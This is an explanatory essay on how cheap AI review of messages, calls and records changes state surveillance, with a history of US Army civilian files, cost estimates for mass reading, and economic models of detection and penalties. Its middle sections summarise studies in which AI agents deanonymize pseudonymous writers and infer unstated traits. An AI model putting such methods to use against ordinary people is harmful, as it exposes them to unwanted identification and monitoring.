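# How Cheap AI Review of Speech and Records Changes State Monitoring and Law Enforcement

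## How the cost of looking limits law enforcement

No state has ever enforced all of its laws. Some offences leave no trace and officials choose to overlook others, but many go unpunished because the state cannot pay enough people to read the letters, listen to the calls or go through the accounts. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do much of that reading for a small fraction of what a clerk or detective costs. Economists, lawyers and political writers disagree about what states will do with the savings and what they should do with them.

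### From a record to a punishment

A case passes through five stages. First the state collects information, such as camera footage of a street, a bank's report or a phone company's call records. Someone then analyses it by reading or listening to it, working out what it means and linking it to other files. If something looks like an offence, an investigator checks the suspicion by interviewing people, visiting a site or obtaining a second record. A court, tribunal or agency then decides the case. Finally the state carries out the punishment by collecting a fine, withdrawing a licence or imprisoning the offender.

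The analysis cost is the cost of the second stage, in which the state reads, interprets and links information that it already holds or can obtain. This cost matters most where analysis is the stage with the least capacity, because that stage, which economists call the binding constraint, limits how many cases the state can complete.

In a hypothetical city that requires a licence for short-term lets, 10,000 hosts let rooms without one. 8,000 of them have left records the city can obtain, such as adverts or messages to guests, but city staff have time to read the records of only 400. The city's investigators could check 1,000 suspects a year and its tribunal could hear 600 cases, but both are limited to the hosts whose records staff have read. The evidence is strong enough against half of the 400, so the city fines 200 hosts. Hiring more investigators or buying more data would not increase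 the number of fines, because staff have no time to read more records.

Now let software read all 8,000 files at almost no cost. The number of suspects rises twentyfold, and the number of fines does not. Investigators check the 1,000 they have time for, half of those cases hold up, and the city fines 500 hosts. The binding constraint has moved from reading to checking. (The example flatters the software, which here flags only real offenders. Any innocent hosts it flagged would use up some of the 1,000 checks.)

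### The Army's files

The labor required to monitor civilians limited the US Army during the Vietnam War. The Army set up an Intelligence Command in 1965, largely to run background checks, and as riots spread through cities, its officers began gathering information on civilians who might be involved in disorder. Former agents testified at Senate hearings that 1,500 plainclothes men had watched, photographed and infiltrated party conventions, peace marches, a union meeting and a church youth group, according to UPI's *Ex-agents describe spying on civilians* (1971). *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), a report by the staff of the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, estimated that the Army held reasonably current files on the political activities of at least 100,000 people with no connection to the armed forces.

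The Army had many agents collecting information but far fewer analysts to read it. *Spies Among Us*, a history of the programme in The American Scholar, reports that agents spent some 26,000 hours on a single protest camp in Washington in 1968. In *Ervin Hearings on Privacy, III*, Senator Sam Ervin (1971) put into the Congressional Record a statement by Edward Sohier, who had worked for 15 months in the headquarters branch that analysed the reports. During that time its domestic section grew from perhaps ten people to about twice that, but the number of incoming reports probably tripled, so each analyst had roughly 50% more to read. The FBI sent foot-high stacks of paper almost daily, and a teletype line brought up to 100 "spot reports" a day, which were short notices of meetings and minor incidents. Sohier remembered one about 200 people who had gathered in a Philadelphia church without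 incident. The analysts threw away nearly all of these reports after reading them.

The Army also had trouble linking one file to another. Laurence Lane, an infantryman who worked in the intelligence office at Fort Carson in Colorado, described in the same set of statements a card index that cross-referenced individuals, cities and organisations. The clerks disliked the filing, and a backlog built up. Soon after the lieutenant who had devised the index left the Army, his successors scrapped it. The Intelligence Command had put about 117,500 documents into computers by the end of 1969, but The American Scholar adds that millions more were waiting. The separate data banks also differed in whom they covered. When staff of the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights searched one Army computer file for 100 well-known Americans listed in another, they found 22. They concluded that the whole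 collection gave officials an "illusion of knowledge".

A shortage of readers explains only part of this failure. Sohier said that the Army had issued no guidelines on whom to watch, so each office decided for itself. Lane recalled a dossier on the comedian and civil rights activist Dick Gregory that rested on unsubstantiated claims and was too slanted to use. A faster reader would have reached the Philadelphia report sooner but still found nothing useful in it. The Army was also not trying to bring prosecutions, so the case shows a limit on what officials could understand and provides little direct evidence of how many offenders a police force could convict. The confusion protected the people in the files less than one might expect, because the Army gave police departments, the CIA, the Passport Office and government employers access to its information.

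The programme's heavy use of labour also made it harder to keep secret, because each of its 1,500 agents was a possible witness. Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, exposed it in a magazine article in January 1970, drawing on conversations with people inside it. Lawrence Baskir, then the Senate subcommittee's chief counsel, describes the response in *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (1974). Senior Army officials issued denials, and for most of that year the Senate staff believed that the Army was mainly watching people involved in violent disturbances. Then a former sergeant, John O'Brien, wrote to say that the Army's targets included elected politicians, among them a sitting senator. Software that reads reports will not decide to expose a programme, although the people who run it may.

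Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* refers to the Army programme in discussing the agreements that the Pentagon announced in May 2026 to put commercial AI models on its classified networks. Earlier software could find a match only after analysts had sorted material into categories such as names and telephone numbers. Language models can process unsorted reports, transcripts and posts, a task that Sohier's section and Lane's clerks could not manage.

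### Surveillance and spying

Computers made some kinds of monitoring cheap decades before language models arrived. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, explains why only some kinds became cheap by distinguishing surveillance from spying. A private detective hired to surveil someone would report where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought. A detective hired to spy on that person would plant a bug or tap the phone and report what the person said.

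Surveillance once meant following someone all day. Phones, payment cards and apps now produce the same information as a by-product. Each location record lists a device, a place and a time, so a simple program can sort millions of records and find all the phones that were in the same place at the same time, without any understanding of the people carrying them.

Wiretaps were easy enough to install, but someone had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them, which took about an hour for each hour of talk. Keyword filters could partly replace listeners. Chinese censors, for example, could block posts that contained particular words, but Schneier calls the method coarse and easy to bypass. He also thinks Google stopped using the contents of Gmail messages to choose ads because keyword data was so poor, though this is his own inference.

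Language models can summarise a long conversation or sort millions of them by topic. Schneier first made this argument in 2023 in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, where he listed requests that would become possible, such as finding who has talked about a given subject in the past month or checking whether anyone told a certain person to do what he did. Such requests can also cover past conversations. An investigator with a wiretap had to pick a target before listening, but one with an archive of stored conversations can start from a topic and find the people who discussed it.

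Video is hard to classify because cameras are a classic tool of surveillance, yet for most purposes a person had to watch the footage. In a June blog post, Schneier (2026) pointed to systems that answer plain-language questions about video, and quoted an official whose country uses them to look for behaviour, such as a vehicle that keeps passing the same spot. The cost of enforcement therefore depends on whether a simple program can sort the material or somebody has to understand it. Much of the material that somebody has to understand is speech, footage, letters and the free-text parts of official records.

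### What an offender risks

The penalty an offender can expect depends on two quantities. Detection probability, *p*, is the chance that the state identifies and sanctions a person who commits an offence. Severity, *f*, is the size of the penalty if it does. Their product, *pf*, is the expected penalty, which is the average penalty per offence, including offences that go unpunished.

In the invented city, 200 of the 10,000 unlicensed hosts are fined, so the probability of detection is 2 per cent. With a fine of $500, the expected penalty is $10. Skipping the licence saves $40, so it is worthwhile for a host who is risk-neutral, meaning that a 2 per cent chance of losing $500 feels no worse than a certain loss of $10. The city can raise the expected penalty to $40 by catching more hosts or increasing the fine.

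| | Hosts fined in a year | Detection probability | Expected penalty at a $500 fine | Fine that brings the expected penalty to $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read 400 files | 200 | 2% | $10 | $2,000 |
| Software reads every file; investigators check 1,000 | 500 | 5% | $25 | $800 |
| Software reads every file; all later stages keep up | 4,000 | 40% | $200 | $100 |

The probability of detection depends on every stage up to the decision. Cheap reading raises it a little if the capacity of investigators and tribunals stays the same, and enormously if that capacity grows to match. The last column shows why the price of reading matters for punishment, since a city that catches more offenders needs a smaller fine for the same deterrent. A real city might not lower its fine, however.

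### Equilibrium

People would change their behaviour in ways the table does not account for. If the expected penalty rose to $200, most hosts would buy a licence. With few offenders left, the city might lay off investigators, cut the fine or use the software to enforce some other rule. Some hosts would reword their adverts to avoid detection by the software. A tribunal that received large numbers of machine-generated accusations might start requiring better evidence.

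An equilibrium is the level of monitoring and offending reached once the state, offenders and courts have all adjusted to costs and to one another, and none has a reason to change again. An equilibrium can be good or bad. The concept is useful because the first effect of a cheaper technology can differ greatly from its lasting effect.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, present a mathematical model in which a regulator chooses how well it can detect harmful conduct. A firm that is caught may pay to redesign the conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. The model has three possible outcomes: the firm complies from the start, it does harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or it keeps redesigning indefinitely. Better AI monitoring can move the firm from endless redesign to stopping when caught, but only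 if the regulator invests beyond a certain threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator can end up with more violations to process and no less harm. The result is not based on data from actual firms, but it shows how the same fall in the cost of detection can have quite different effects.

### Four views of cheap review

The economic view treats detection as something the state buys. *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (Posner, 1985) dates the modern form of this approach to Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment. On this view, when the price of detection falls, the state should buy more of it and can deter the same offences with milder penalties.

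According to the obscurity view, people have long had privacy that no statute gave them, because facts about them were public or on file but hard to find and assemble. Lawyers call this practical obscurity. Cheap AI review removes that protection, so on this view legislators and courts should replace it with rules.

According to the misuse view, officials who can enforce the law cheaply, or at a profit, will do so for their own ends as well as the public's. The economist David Friedman's *The Case Against Efficient Punishment* illustrates this incentive with American police departments that profit from the property they seize.

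According to the bottleneck view, once AI makes review cheap, the later stages will limit enforcement, as they do in the invented city. Human reviewers and courts can handle only a limited number of cases, and offenders learn to evade the software, so AI review will produce many more flags than completed cases.

The four views disagree on three questions. The first is whether states will pursue the most harmful offences they used to miss, the trivial ones that are easiest to find in records, or whichever ones embarrass the government's opponents. The second is what will happen to penalties, since legislators set many of them when offenders were rarely caught, and nothing obliges anyone to lower them. The third is which limits on enforcement will survive once AI makes review cheap, and which should be kept. Today, a warrant requirement, a rule that evidence must go before a human judge, and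 a shortage of investigators all slow the state down.

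## What it costs to review speech and records

All four views assume that AI has made review much cheaper. A cheap model can now sort a billion short written messages for about $10,000, while paying people just to read them would cost about $100 million. The saving is much smaller when the state has to transcribe speech, find out who wrote something or have a person check the result.

### Human listeners and readers

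American courts publish the cost of wiretaps, which gives a rough price for listening to people. According to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, the average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963 to install and monitor. The average tap ran for 47 days, so the price was roughly $2,000 a day. Only 804 of the year's 1,735 authorisations came with cost data, and one large case can distort the average. U.S. Courts reported an average of $80,730 for 2024 but about $1.7 million for 2023, when a single investigation in Suffolk, New York, raised the figure.

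Most of what wiretap listeners hear is of no use to them. In *Wiretap Report 2005*, officials classed 22 per cent of intercepted communications as incriminating. Under the average order that year, officials intercepted the communications of 107 people. In 2025, a narcotics wiretap in Hampden, Massachusetts, collected 315,815 messages in 98 days, or more than 3,200 a day.

Lawyers face a similar task in litigation, where each side may have to search huge collections of email and files for relevant documents. Between December 2025 and February 2026, for *The Pricing Pulse*, the trade publisher ComplexDiscovery (2026) surveyed 53 practitioners about prices. Thirty per cent put the price of review by lawyers working on site at $0.50 to $1.00 per document, 23 per cent put it above $1.00, and only 4 per cent put it below $0.50. Many did not know, perhaps because firms more often bill by the hour.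 At $0.50 or more per document, reviewing a million documents costs at least $500,000.

*Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared people and AI models on reviewing legal invoices, which involves checking each line against billing rules. The task resembles checking an expense claim or a tax return. Lawyers took 194 to 316 seconds per invoice, and human review cost $4.27 on average. The fastest model took 3.6 seconds, and AI cut the cost by 99.97 per cent. The best model also made the right approval decision more often, at 92 per cent compared with at most 72 per cent for experienced lawyers.

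### Tracking became cheap first

The cost of following people fell long before the cost of reviewing their speech and records. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what federal agents would spend to track one vehicle, to help judges decide when new tracking methods need legal limits. To follow a car through a city without being noticed, agents need about five cars, so that one is in position whichever way the driver turns. At $50 an hour per agent, plus fuel, this costs $275 an hour.

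A radio beeper attached to the suspect's car reduces the team to two agents in one vehicle, at $105 to $113 an hour. A GPS device requires no pursuers. Two agents spend an hour fitting it and another hour removing it, and the tracking service charges $40 a month. The total is $240, or $10 an hour for one day of tracking and $0.36 an hour over 28 days. Phone companies could supply a customer's location for between $0.04 and $5.21 an hour, depending on the company and the length of the investigation. Over 28 days, the five cars would cost $184,800, 770 times as much as the GPS device.

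Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of reviewing what the police collected, which is small for location records but large for recorded conversations.

### The price of a token

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 words of English. The companies charge one rate for the text the model reads (input) and a higher rate for the text it writes (output).

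OpenAI released a small model called GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Luna suits routine work such as extracting facts and summarising. On OpenAI's price list, the flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, costs exactly 100 times as much for both input and output. OpenAI adds 10 per cent for access through a service that meets FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud software.

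Luna's price had fallen tenfold in three months, from $1.00 for the previous version in June to $0.20 in July and $0.10 for the new version in September (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Agencies that do not want to send intercepted messages to a private company also have a cheap option in DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. It went on sale in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, but running it privately would cost a different amount because the agency would have to pay for the machines.

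Prices have fallen just as steeply over the longer term. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price per million tokens fell from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Customers now get a better model for the same ten cents. Even the 2025 Gemini model beat GPT-4, which had cost $30 per million tokens, on most standard tests.

Prices per token can mislead, because newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running a whole test at a given level of performance. Between April 2024 and November 2025, this cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year. On a test of difficult science questions, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost for the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. If the same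 pattern holds for monitoring, difficult inferences are becoming cheaper faster than simple sorting, which was already cheap.

Over the same period, the cost of running the newest and most capable models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. Total spending can also rise even when prices fall. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that passes customers' requests to many models, showing that total spending grew while the cost per token fell to 43 per cent of its April 2026 level. A monitoring agency might respond to lower prices in the same way, by reviewing more material.

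### A billion messages

Suppose an agency holds a billion text messages of 50 tokens each, which is 50 billion tokens or about 37.5 billion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 2.5 million hours to read them, which is a year's work for about 1,250 people. At $40 an hour, that would cost $100 million, compared with $5,000 for Luna to read the same messages.

The agency also has to pay for the model's instructions and answers. If it sends messages in groups of 100, with 500 tokens of instructions for each group, the instructions add 5 billion tokens and cost $500. If Luna outputs a ten-token label for each message, the labels add 10 billion tokens and cost $5,000. Including the cost of processing the messages themselves, the total is $10,500.

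Some messages take a little thought to understand. Models can reason before answering by writing out intermediate steps, which the company bills as output. Using 200 tokens of reasoning per message adds $100,000 to the bill.

| Reader | Work included | Cost | Saving compared with human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at $40 an hour | Reading | $100 million | |
| GPT-6 Luna | Reading | $5,000 | 20,000-fold |
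| GPT-6 Luna | Reading, instructions and a label | $10,500 | 9,500-fold |
| GPT-6 Luna | The same, with 200 tokens of reasoning | $110,500 | 900-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, with 200 tokens of reasoning | $11.05 million | 9-fold |

To save money, an agency could use the best model for only part of the job. Luna could label every message with reasoning turned off, and one message in every thousand could then go to Astra for closer study. The second step would cost about $11,000, and the whole job less than $22,000. On the same assumptions about length, Luna could label every message from the Hampden wiretap for less than $4.

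Speech costs more to review than text because software has to transcribe it first. OpenAI charges $0.017 a minute for live transcription, or about $1 an hour. An hour of conversation produces perhaps 12,000 tokens, which Luna can process for about a tenth of a cent, so transcription accounts for nearly the whole cost. The total is about one-fortieth of the cost of a listener paid $40 an hour. That saving is still enough to change what an agency can afford, but it is far less than the 20,000-fold saving on text.

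Very large collections remain expensive to read in full. Just Security describes a commercial database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day. Several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to it. If each record were 50 tokens long, reading them all with Luna would cost $500,000 a day, or more than $180 million a year. An agency would be wise to discard most of the records with a simple filter first.

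### Putting a name to a text

Many messages and posts are of little use to an investigator without the author's name. People who write under pseudonyms have relied on the hours it takes a skilled investigator to trace them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do this work instead.

The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised what each user had written and removed names, account handles and links. The researchers then gave each summary to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and choose what to look up next. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, or 67 per cent, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. Of the names it gave, 90 per cent were correct.

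In a second experiment, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. Software first compared summaries of the accounts and picked the 100 most similar to each profile. A cheap model then chose the most likely match, and a more expensive one checked it. When they accepted only the most confident matches, so that 99 per cent were correct, the system found 45.1 per cent of the people. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as city, employer and programming language, found 0.1 per cent.

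Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, since someone who links an account to a real name may not have tried to hide. People who write more are also easier to identify. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two artificial accounts, and had the system match the pairs. With precision held at 90 per cent, it matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both accounts and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

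In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews about work, based on public facts about real people. They removed direct identifiers and asked 15 configurations of AI models to name the person behind each interview. The best five identified the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of interviews. Two of those five used models that anyone can download, so an agency could run them without a company monitoring its use.

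Wen and Li's results on real interviews were much lower. They could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent, among 1,250 anonymised interviews that the AI company Anthropic had released. This figure may be too low, because nobody outside the company has a list of the interviewees' names. The figure for the artificial interviews may be too high, because they drew on people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own websites. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how often a searcher limited to the open web could identify an ordinary person. A government can also search tax files, phone records and visa applications, which these experiments did not cover.

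AI adds less where older methods already worked well. In 2006, researchers showed that they could identify Netflix customers in an anonymised set of film ratings by comparing it with public reviews. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated this with AI agents. When given the least information, the agents identified 79.2 per cent of people, compared with 56.0 per cent for a classical matching program. Ratings come as tables of titles and scores, which a simple program can handle far better than years of rambling comments.

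Removing names from a document gives limited protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had already traced to their speakers. At least one model could still identify the speaker in 85.3 per cent of them, often from the remaining details of a career or project.

### Inferring what people did not say

Models can also work out facts that a writer never states. A person might reveal their home city by complaining about a particular junction on the way to work. Lermen and colleagues cite studies in which models inferred location, occupation and income from ordinary online posts. One system, AutoProfiler, uses four cooperating AI agents to collect personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts, and its developers reported that it was 85 to 92 per cent accurate.

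A patient reader could make many of these inferences. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) notes that others, such as recognising a writer's native language from their writing in a second language, would normally require an expert. AI therefore saves an agency the cost of hiring specialists as well as ordinary readers.

The searches by topic that Schneier described can extend to personal traits. According to Just Security, an analyst can ask a model to find everyone in a dataset who seems to hold a certain political opinion.

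### Costs that have fallen less

Cheaper review helps an agency only if it can obtain the text. American police encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not decipher the messages in 486. A wiretap also needs a court order, which lasts 30 days unless a judge extends it. Companies can charge for records. In 2009, according to figures that Bankston and Soltani cite, T-Mobile charged police $100 a day to track a phone, while Sprint charged $30 a month. Agencies can also buy data from commercial brokers without a court order. The Pentagon has not disclosed how much it buys.

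Before a model can use raw files, someone has to collect them from different systems, remove duplicates, scan paper and check whether records with the same name belong to the same person. Litigation gives a rough idea of the expense. *Learning from Litigation* (2024) puts document review at about 66 per cent of spending on electronic evidence, so if review became free, a company would still pay the other third for work such as collecting, processing and storing files. Models can help with some of the preparation, as when Lermen and colleagues used one to discard uninformative comments, but they cannot retrieve files that another agency refuses to share.

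The cost of human checking depends on how many items the software flags. By 2024, AI tools had reduced the price of reading a legal document to about $0.002, and *Learning from Litigation* found that most of the remaining expense came from people reviewing the documents the tools had picked out. Suppose Luna flags one in a thousand of the billion messages in the example, and a person spends five minutes on each flagged message. Checking those million messages would cost $3.3 million, more than 300 times the cost of reading and labeling the full billion.

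An agency could save money by checking only the doubtful cases, if models could reliably identify them. The evidence is mixed. Just Security cites a study of five language models that overestimated their chances of being right by 20 to 60 per cent. Wen and Li found better results for six of their configurations. When they kept only the names that a model gave with high or very high confidence, precision rose from 18–45 per cent to 89–97 per cent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, 97 per cent of the "very high" answers were correct but only 44 per cent of the "high" ones. An agency would have to test each new model on cases with known answers before relying on its confidence ratings.

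## The case that cheaper detection should bring more detection and milder penalties

In the basic economic theory of law enforcement, a state that can detect offences more cheaply should catch a larger share of offenders, though the increase is far smaller than one might expect from the fall in price. The economic case for also punishing each offender less depends on drawbacks of harsh punishment that the basic theory leaves out.

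### Gains, harms and monitoring

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. He answered that the state should choose the mix of detection and punishment that minimises the total loss from offences, policing and punishment. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, brought together the results of the several hundred articles that followed in one framework.

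In the simplest version, each person can commit one offence, which would bring them a gain, *g*, and do harm, *h*, to others. A risk-neutral person offends if *g* is greater than the expected penalty, *pf*. Gains differ from person to person, with density *z*(*g*), the share of people, per dollar, whose gain is close to *g*.

An invented county has 10,000 builders, each with a load of rubble to get rid of. Dumping it in a field is a fairly serious offence, because clearing it up costs the county $1,000 (*h*). A builder who dumps gains by not paying a licensed tip. The savings are spread evenly across builders from nothing to $2,000, so *z* is 1/2,000 throughout. The highest fine a builder could pay is $10,000. The county finds dumpers by going through waste records, adverts for cheap clearance and messages from customers.

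Let *k* be the cost, per builder, of monitoring so thorough that no dumper would escape a fine. Monitoring that catches a share *p* of dumpers costs *kp*. Welfare per builder is then

*W* = ∫ (*g* − *h*) *z*(*g*) d*g* − *kp*,

where the integral runs from *pf* upwards, because only builders whose gain exceeds *pf* dump their loads. Some of this dumping raises welfare. A builder who would have to pay $1,500 at the tip saves more than the $1,000 the county spends on clearing up. A builder who would have paid $300 causes a net loss of $700. Fines do not appear in the equation because they only move money from the builder to the county.

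To find the best level of detection, suppose the county raises *p* very slightly. For each unit of *p*, the expected penalty rises by *f* dollars, which deters *z*(*pf*) × *f* builders. These are the builders who were almost indifferent, so each had a gain of about *pf*, and society saves *h* − *pf* when one of them goes to the tip. The county should keep adding detection until the saving equals the cost:

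(*h* − *pf*) · *z*(*pf*) · *f* = *k*

Polinsky and Shavell give a more general version of this condition, in which each extra dollar of monitoring raises detection by less than the one before.

### A hundredfold saving doubles detection

Suppose *k* is $2,500 when people do the reading. Solving the condition gives an expected penalty of $500 and a detection probability of 5 per cent, so three quarters of the builders dump their rubble. If software reduces *k* to $25, the best expected penalty rises to $995 and the best detection probability to 9.95 per cent, and just over half of the builders still dump.

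The reason is that each step up in detection deters builders with larger gains, so each step does less good.

| Detection raised | Extra builders deterred | Net loss avoided | Cost at *k* = $2,500 | Cost at *k* = $25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 4% to 5% | 500 | $275,000 | $250,000 | $2,500 |
| From 5% to 6% | 500 | $225,000 | $250,000 | $2,500 |
| From 9% to 10% | 500 | $25,000 | $250,000 | $2,500 |
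| From 10% to 11% | 500 | −$25,000 | $250,000 | $2,500 |

At the old price, raising the detection rate from 5 to 6 per cent costs more than it saves. At the new price, raising the rate is worthwhile almost up to 10 per cent, where the expected penalty equals the harm. Above 10 per cent, the county would deter builders whose savings from dumping exceed the $1,000 harm, so more detection would reduce welfare even if it were free.

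The county ends up spending about $25,000 on monitoring instead of $1.25 million. It fines 500 builders instead of 375. So in this model most of the benefit of cheaper review comes as a lower bill and fewer offences, with only a modest increase in the number of people the county punishes. (At any *k* above $5,000 it would do best not to look at all, a threshold that matters more for minor offences.)

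A hundredfold fall in *k* is also a generous assumption, because *k* covers every step up to the fine, and software makes only the reading cheap. Dumpers who take cash and write nothing down would remain expensive to find.

### Why the basic model keeps the highest fine

The fine in this example stays at $10,000 however cheap monitoring becomes. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, explain why with similar numbers. A state that fines offenders $4,000 and catches a quarter of them has an expected penalty of $1,000. If it raised the fine to $10,000 and caught only a tenth, the expected penalty would be the same. Risk-neutral offenders would behave as before, and the state would save most of what it spends on detection. The same argument applies to any fine lower than the most offenders can pay.

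Becker thought this reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction. Police and judges visibly cost money, while longer sentences seem to cost nothing extra if fewer people serve them.

The argument stops working only when detection is completely free. The county could then catch every dumper and charge each of them $1,000, which is the policy Becker derives for the case where catching and convicting people costs nothing. But in the basic model, catching a tenth of them and charging $10,000 is equally good.

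Cheaper detection nevertheless makes milder penalties much more affordable. If the county wants an expected penalty of $1,000 but would prefer a fine of $2,000 to one of $10,000, it has to raise detection from 10 to 50 per cent. This adds $1,000 per builder to the cost of monitoring when *k* is $2,500, but only $10 when *k* is $25. At the lower figure, any drawback of harsh fines worth more than $10 per builder is enough to justify the milder fine.

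The case for milder penalties holds only if the expected penalty is already about right. Polinsky and Shavell thought it was usually too low in America, and in 2005 they suggested doubling many fines and spending less on enforcement. They put the chance of a tax audit at 1.7 per cent and the usual civil penalty at 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, so someone who withheld a dollar could expect to pay back about two cents. At that penalty, a risk-neutral person gains by evading tax until the chance of detection reaches 83 per cent. A tax agency that used AI to catch ten times as many evaders would still catch only 17 per cent of them, so the theory would give it no reason to cut the penalty.

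### People who fear large losses

Most people are risk-averse about money, and would rather lose $1,000 for certain than face a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000. Harsh, rare fines therefore hurt them more than smaller, certain fines that take the same amount on average.

A hypothetical builder has $10,000, and his satisfaction equals the square root of his wealth, so it starts at 100. A $1,000 fine that he is sure to pay lowers it to 94.9. A 5.1 per cent chance of losing everything lowers it to the same level on average, so the two threats deter him equally. But the sure fine brings the county $1,000, while the rare one brings in an average of $513. Nobody receives the other $487, which is the cost to the builder of bearing the risk, and taxpayers have to make up the lost revenue.

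Polinsky and Shavell argue that when detection is cheap enough and people are not too poor, the best fine for risk-averse people is below the maximum. If detection were free, the best policy would be to catch everyone and set the fine equal to the harm, since this removes the risk entirely. If detection costs almost nothing, the best policy must be close to this.

Their argument applies to strict liability, under which anyone who causes harm pays. Many rules instead punish only those who fall short of a standard, such as a requirement that builders use a licensed tip when doing so costs less than the harm it prevents. Builders can avoid the risk of a fine by complying. If everyone complies and officials never make mistakes, nobody pays the fine, so setting it as high as the law allows puts nobody at risk. Risk aversion is then a reason for milder fines only to the extent that officials punish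 people who complied.

### Punishment that costs money

Prison is expensive for the state and miserable for the prisoner, and unlike a fine, it gives nobody a matching benefit. In theory, long sentences can still be best when detection becomes cheap, even though these drawbacks seem to favor using less prison. If a state doubles sentences and halves the chance of conviction, it holds the same number of people on average and spends less on police. Polinsky and Shavell show that the longest possible sentence is still best for offenders who are risk-neutral about prison.

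The conclusion changes if the early part of a sentence deters the most. Polinsky and Shavell think this plausible, because the stigma of having been to prison may be large and because people discount distant years. If ten years feels only five times as bad as one, a 2 per cent chance of ten years deters as much as a 10 per cent chance of one year, but it uses twice as much prison time, an average of 0.2 years per offence instead of 0.1. The long sentence then makes sense only as long as raising detection to 10 per cent would cost more than the extra prison time.

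There is evidence that offenders respond this way. Doleac (2024), who works on criminal justice at the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, concludes that raising the chance that offenders face consequences deters crime more effectively than longer or harsher punishment. Becker had noted that judges believed this, and that it implies offenders are willing to gamble on a long sentence. A person who dislikes gambling with money can still reasonably give the tenth year in prison less weight than the first.

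Becker's own model, which allows for costly punishment, comes closest to the advice economists usually give. He found that better police technology, such as fingerprinting and computers, might raise or lower the best level of detection but would reduce the best level of punishment. When each offence costs less to solve, the state has less reason to deter another by threatening a severe sentence. He suggested that this could explain why punishments had become milder over the long run.

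Harsh penalties can also make offenders harder to convict. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. Polinsky and Shavell (1990) add in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* that people facing larger fines will try harder to hide.

The same article raises a serious objection to catching everyone, which is that imposing each fine has its own cost beyond detection and can include staff time and negotiation. Suppose the county can detect every dumper for free but has to spend $3,000 to make one pay. Fining every dumper would cost $3,000 per offence, while fining one in ten would cost an average of $300 per offence. Polinsky and Shavell find that even with free detection, the best probability may be below 100 per cent, and that cheaper detection may raise or lower it. They also find that the fine should include the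 cost of imposing it. With harm of $10,000, a 50 per cent chance of detection and a $3,000 cost of imposing the fine, the right fine is $23,000. Cheap review would favour mild, frequent fines most clearly where imposing them is also cheap, as with an automatic penalty that few people contest.

### Small and large offences

A state that always used the highest penalty would give offenders no reason to stop at a small offence. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published 1970), Stigler writes that a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5 "had just as well take $5,000". Economists call the extra threat attached to a worse offence marginal deterrence.

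Some of the county's builders might have a load containing asbestos, which does $5,000 of harm. With a $10,000 fine for any kind of dumping and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1,000 for either load, far less than the harm from asbestos. The county cannot raise the fine because builders have no more money, so it must catch half of those who dump asbestos to make their expected penalty $5,000. If the same monitoring reveals both kinds of load, as in general enforcement, the right fine for plain rubble falls to $2,000.

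Monitoring at 50 per cent would previously have cost $1,250 per builder, so the county would have had to accept a crude scale of penalties. With *k* at $25, it costs $12.50. The county can now afford a graded scale, on which nearly all penalties are below the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell show that where a person can choose between a small and a large offence, the fine for the smaller one should be lower still, because some people will switch to it from the larger one.

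The argument does not support milder penalties for the worst offences, which still carry the heaviest ones. It also matters little where people rarely choose between a less serious and a more serious version of the same act.

### Penalties that fall on innocent people

Software that reads everyone's records will sometimes accuse people who have done nothing wrong. Polinsky and Shavell include such mistakes by letting the state wrongly clear a share ε_A of the guilty people it examines and wrongly punish a share ε_C of the innocent. A risk-neutral person then offends if

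*g* > (1 − ε_A − ε_C) *pf*.

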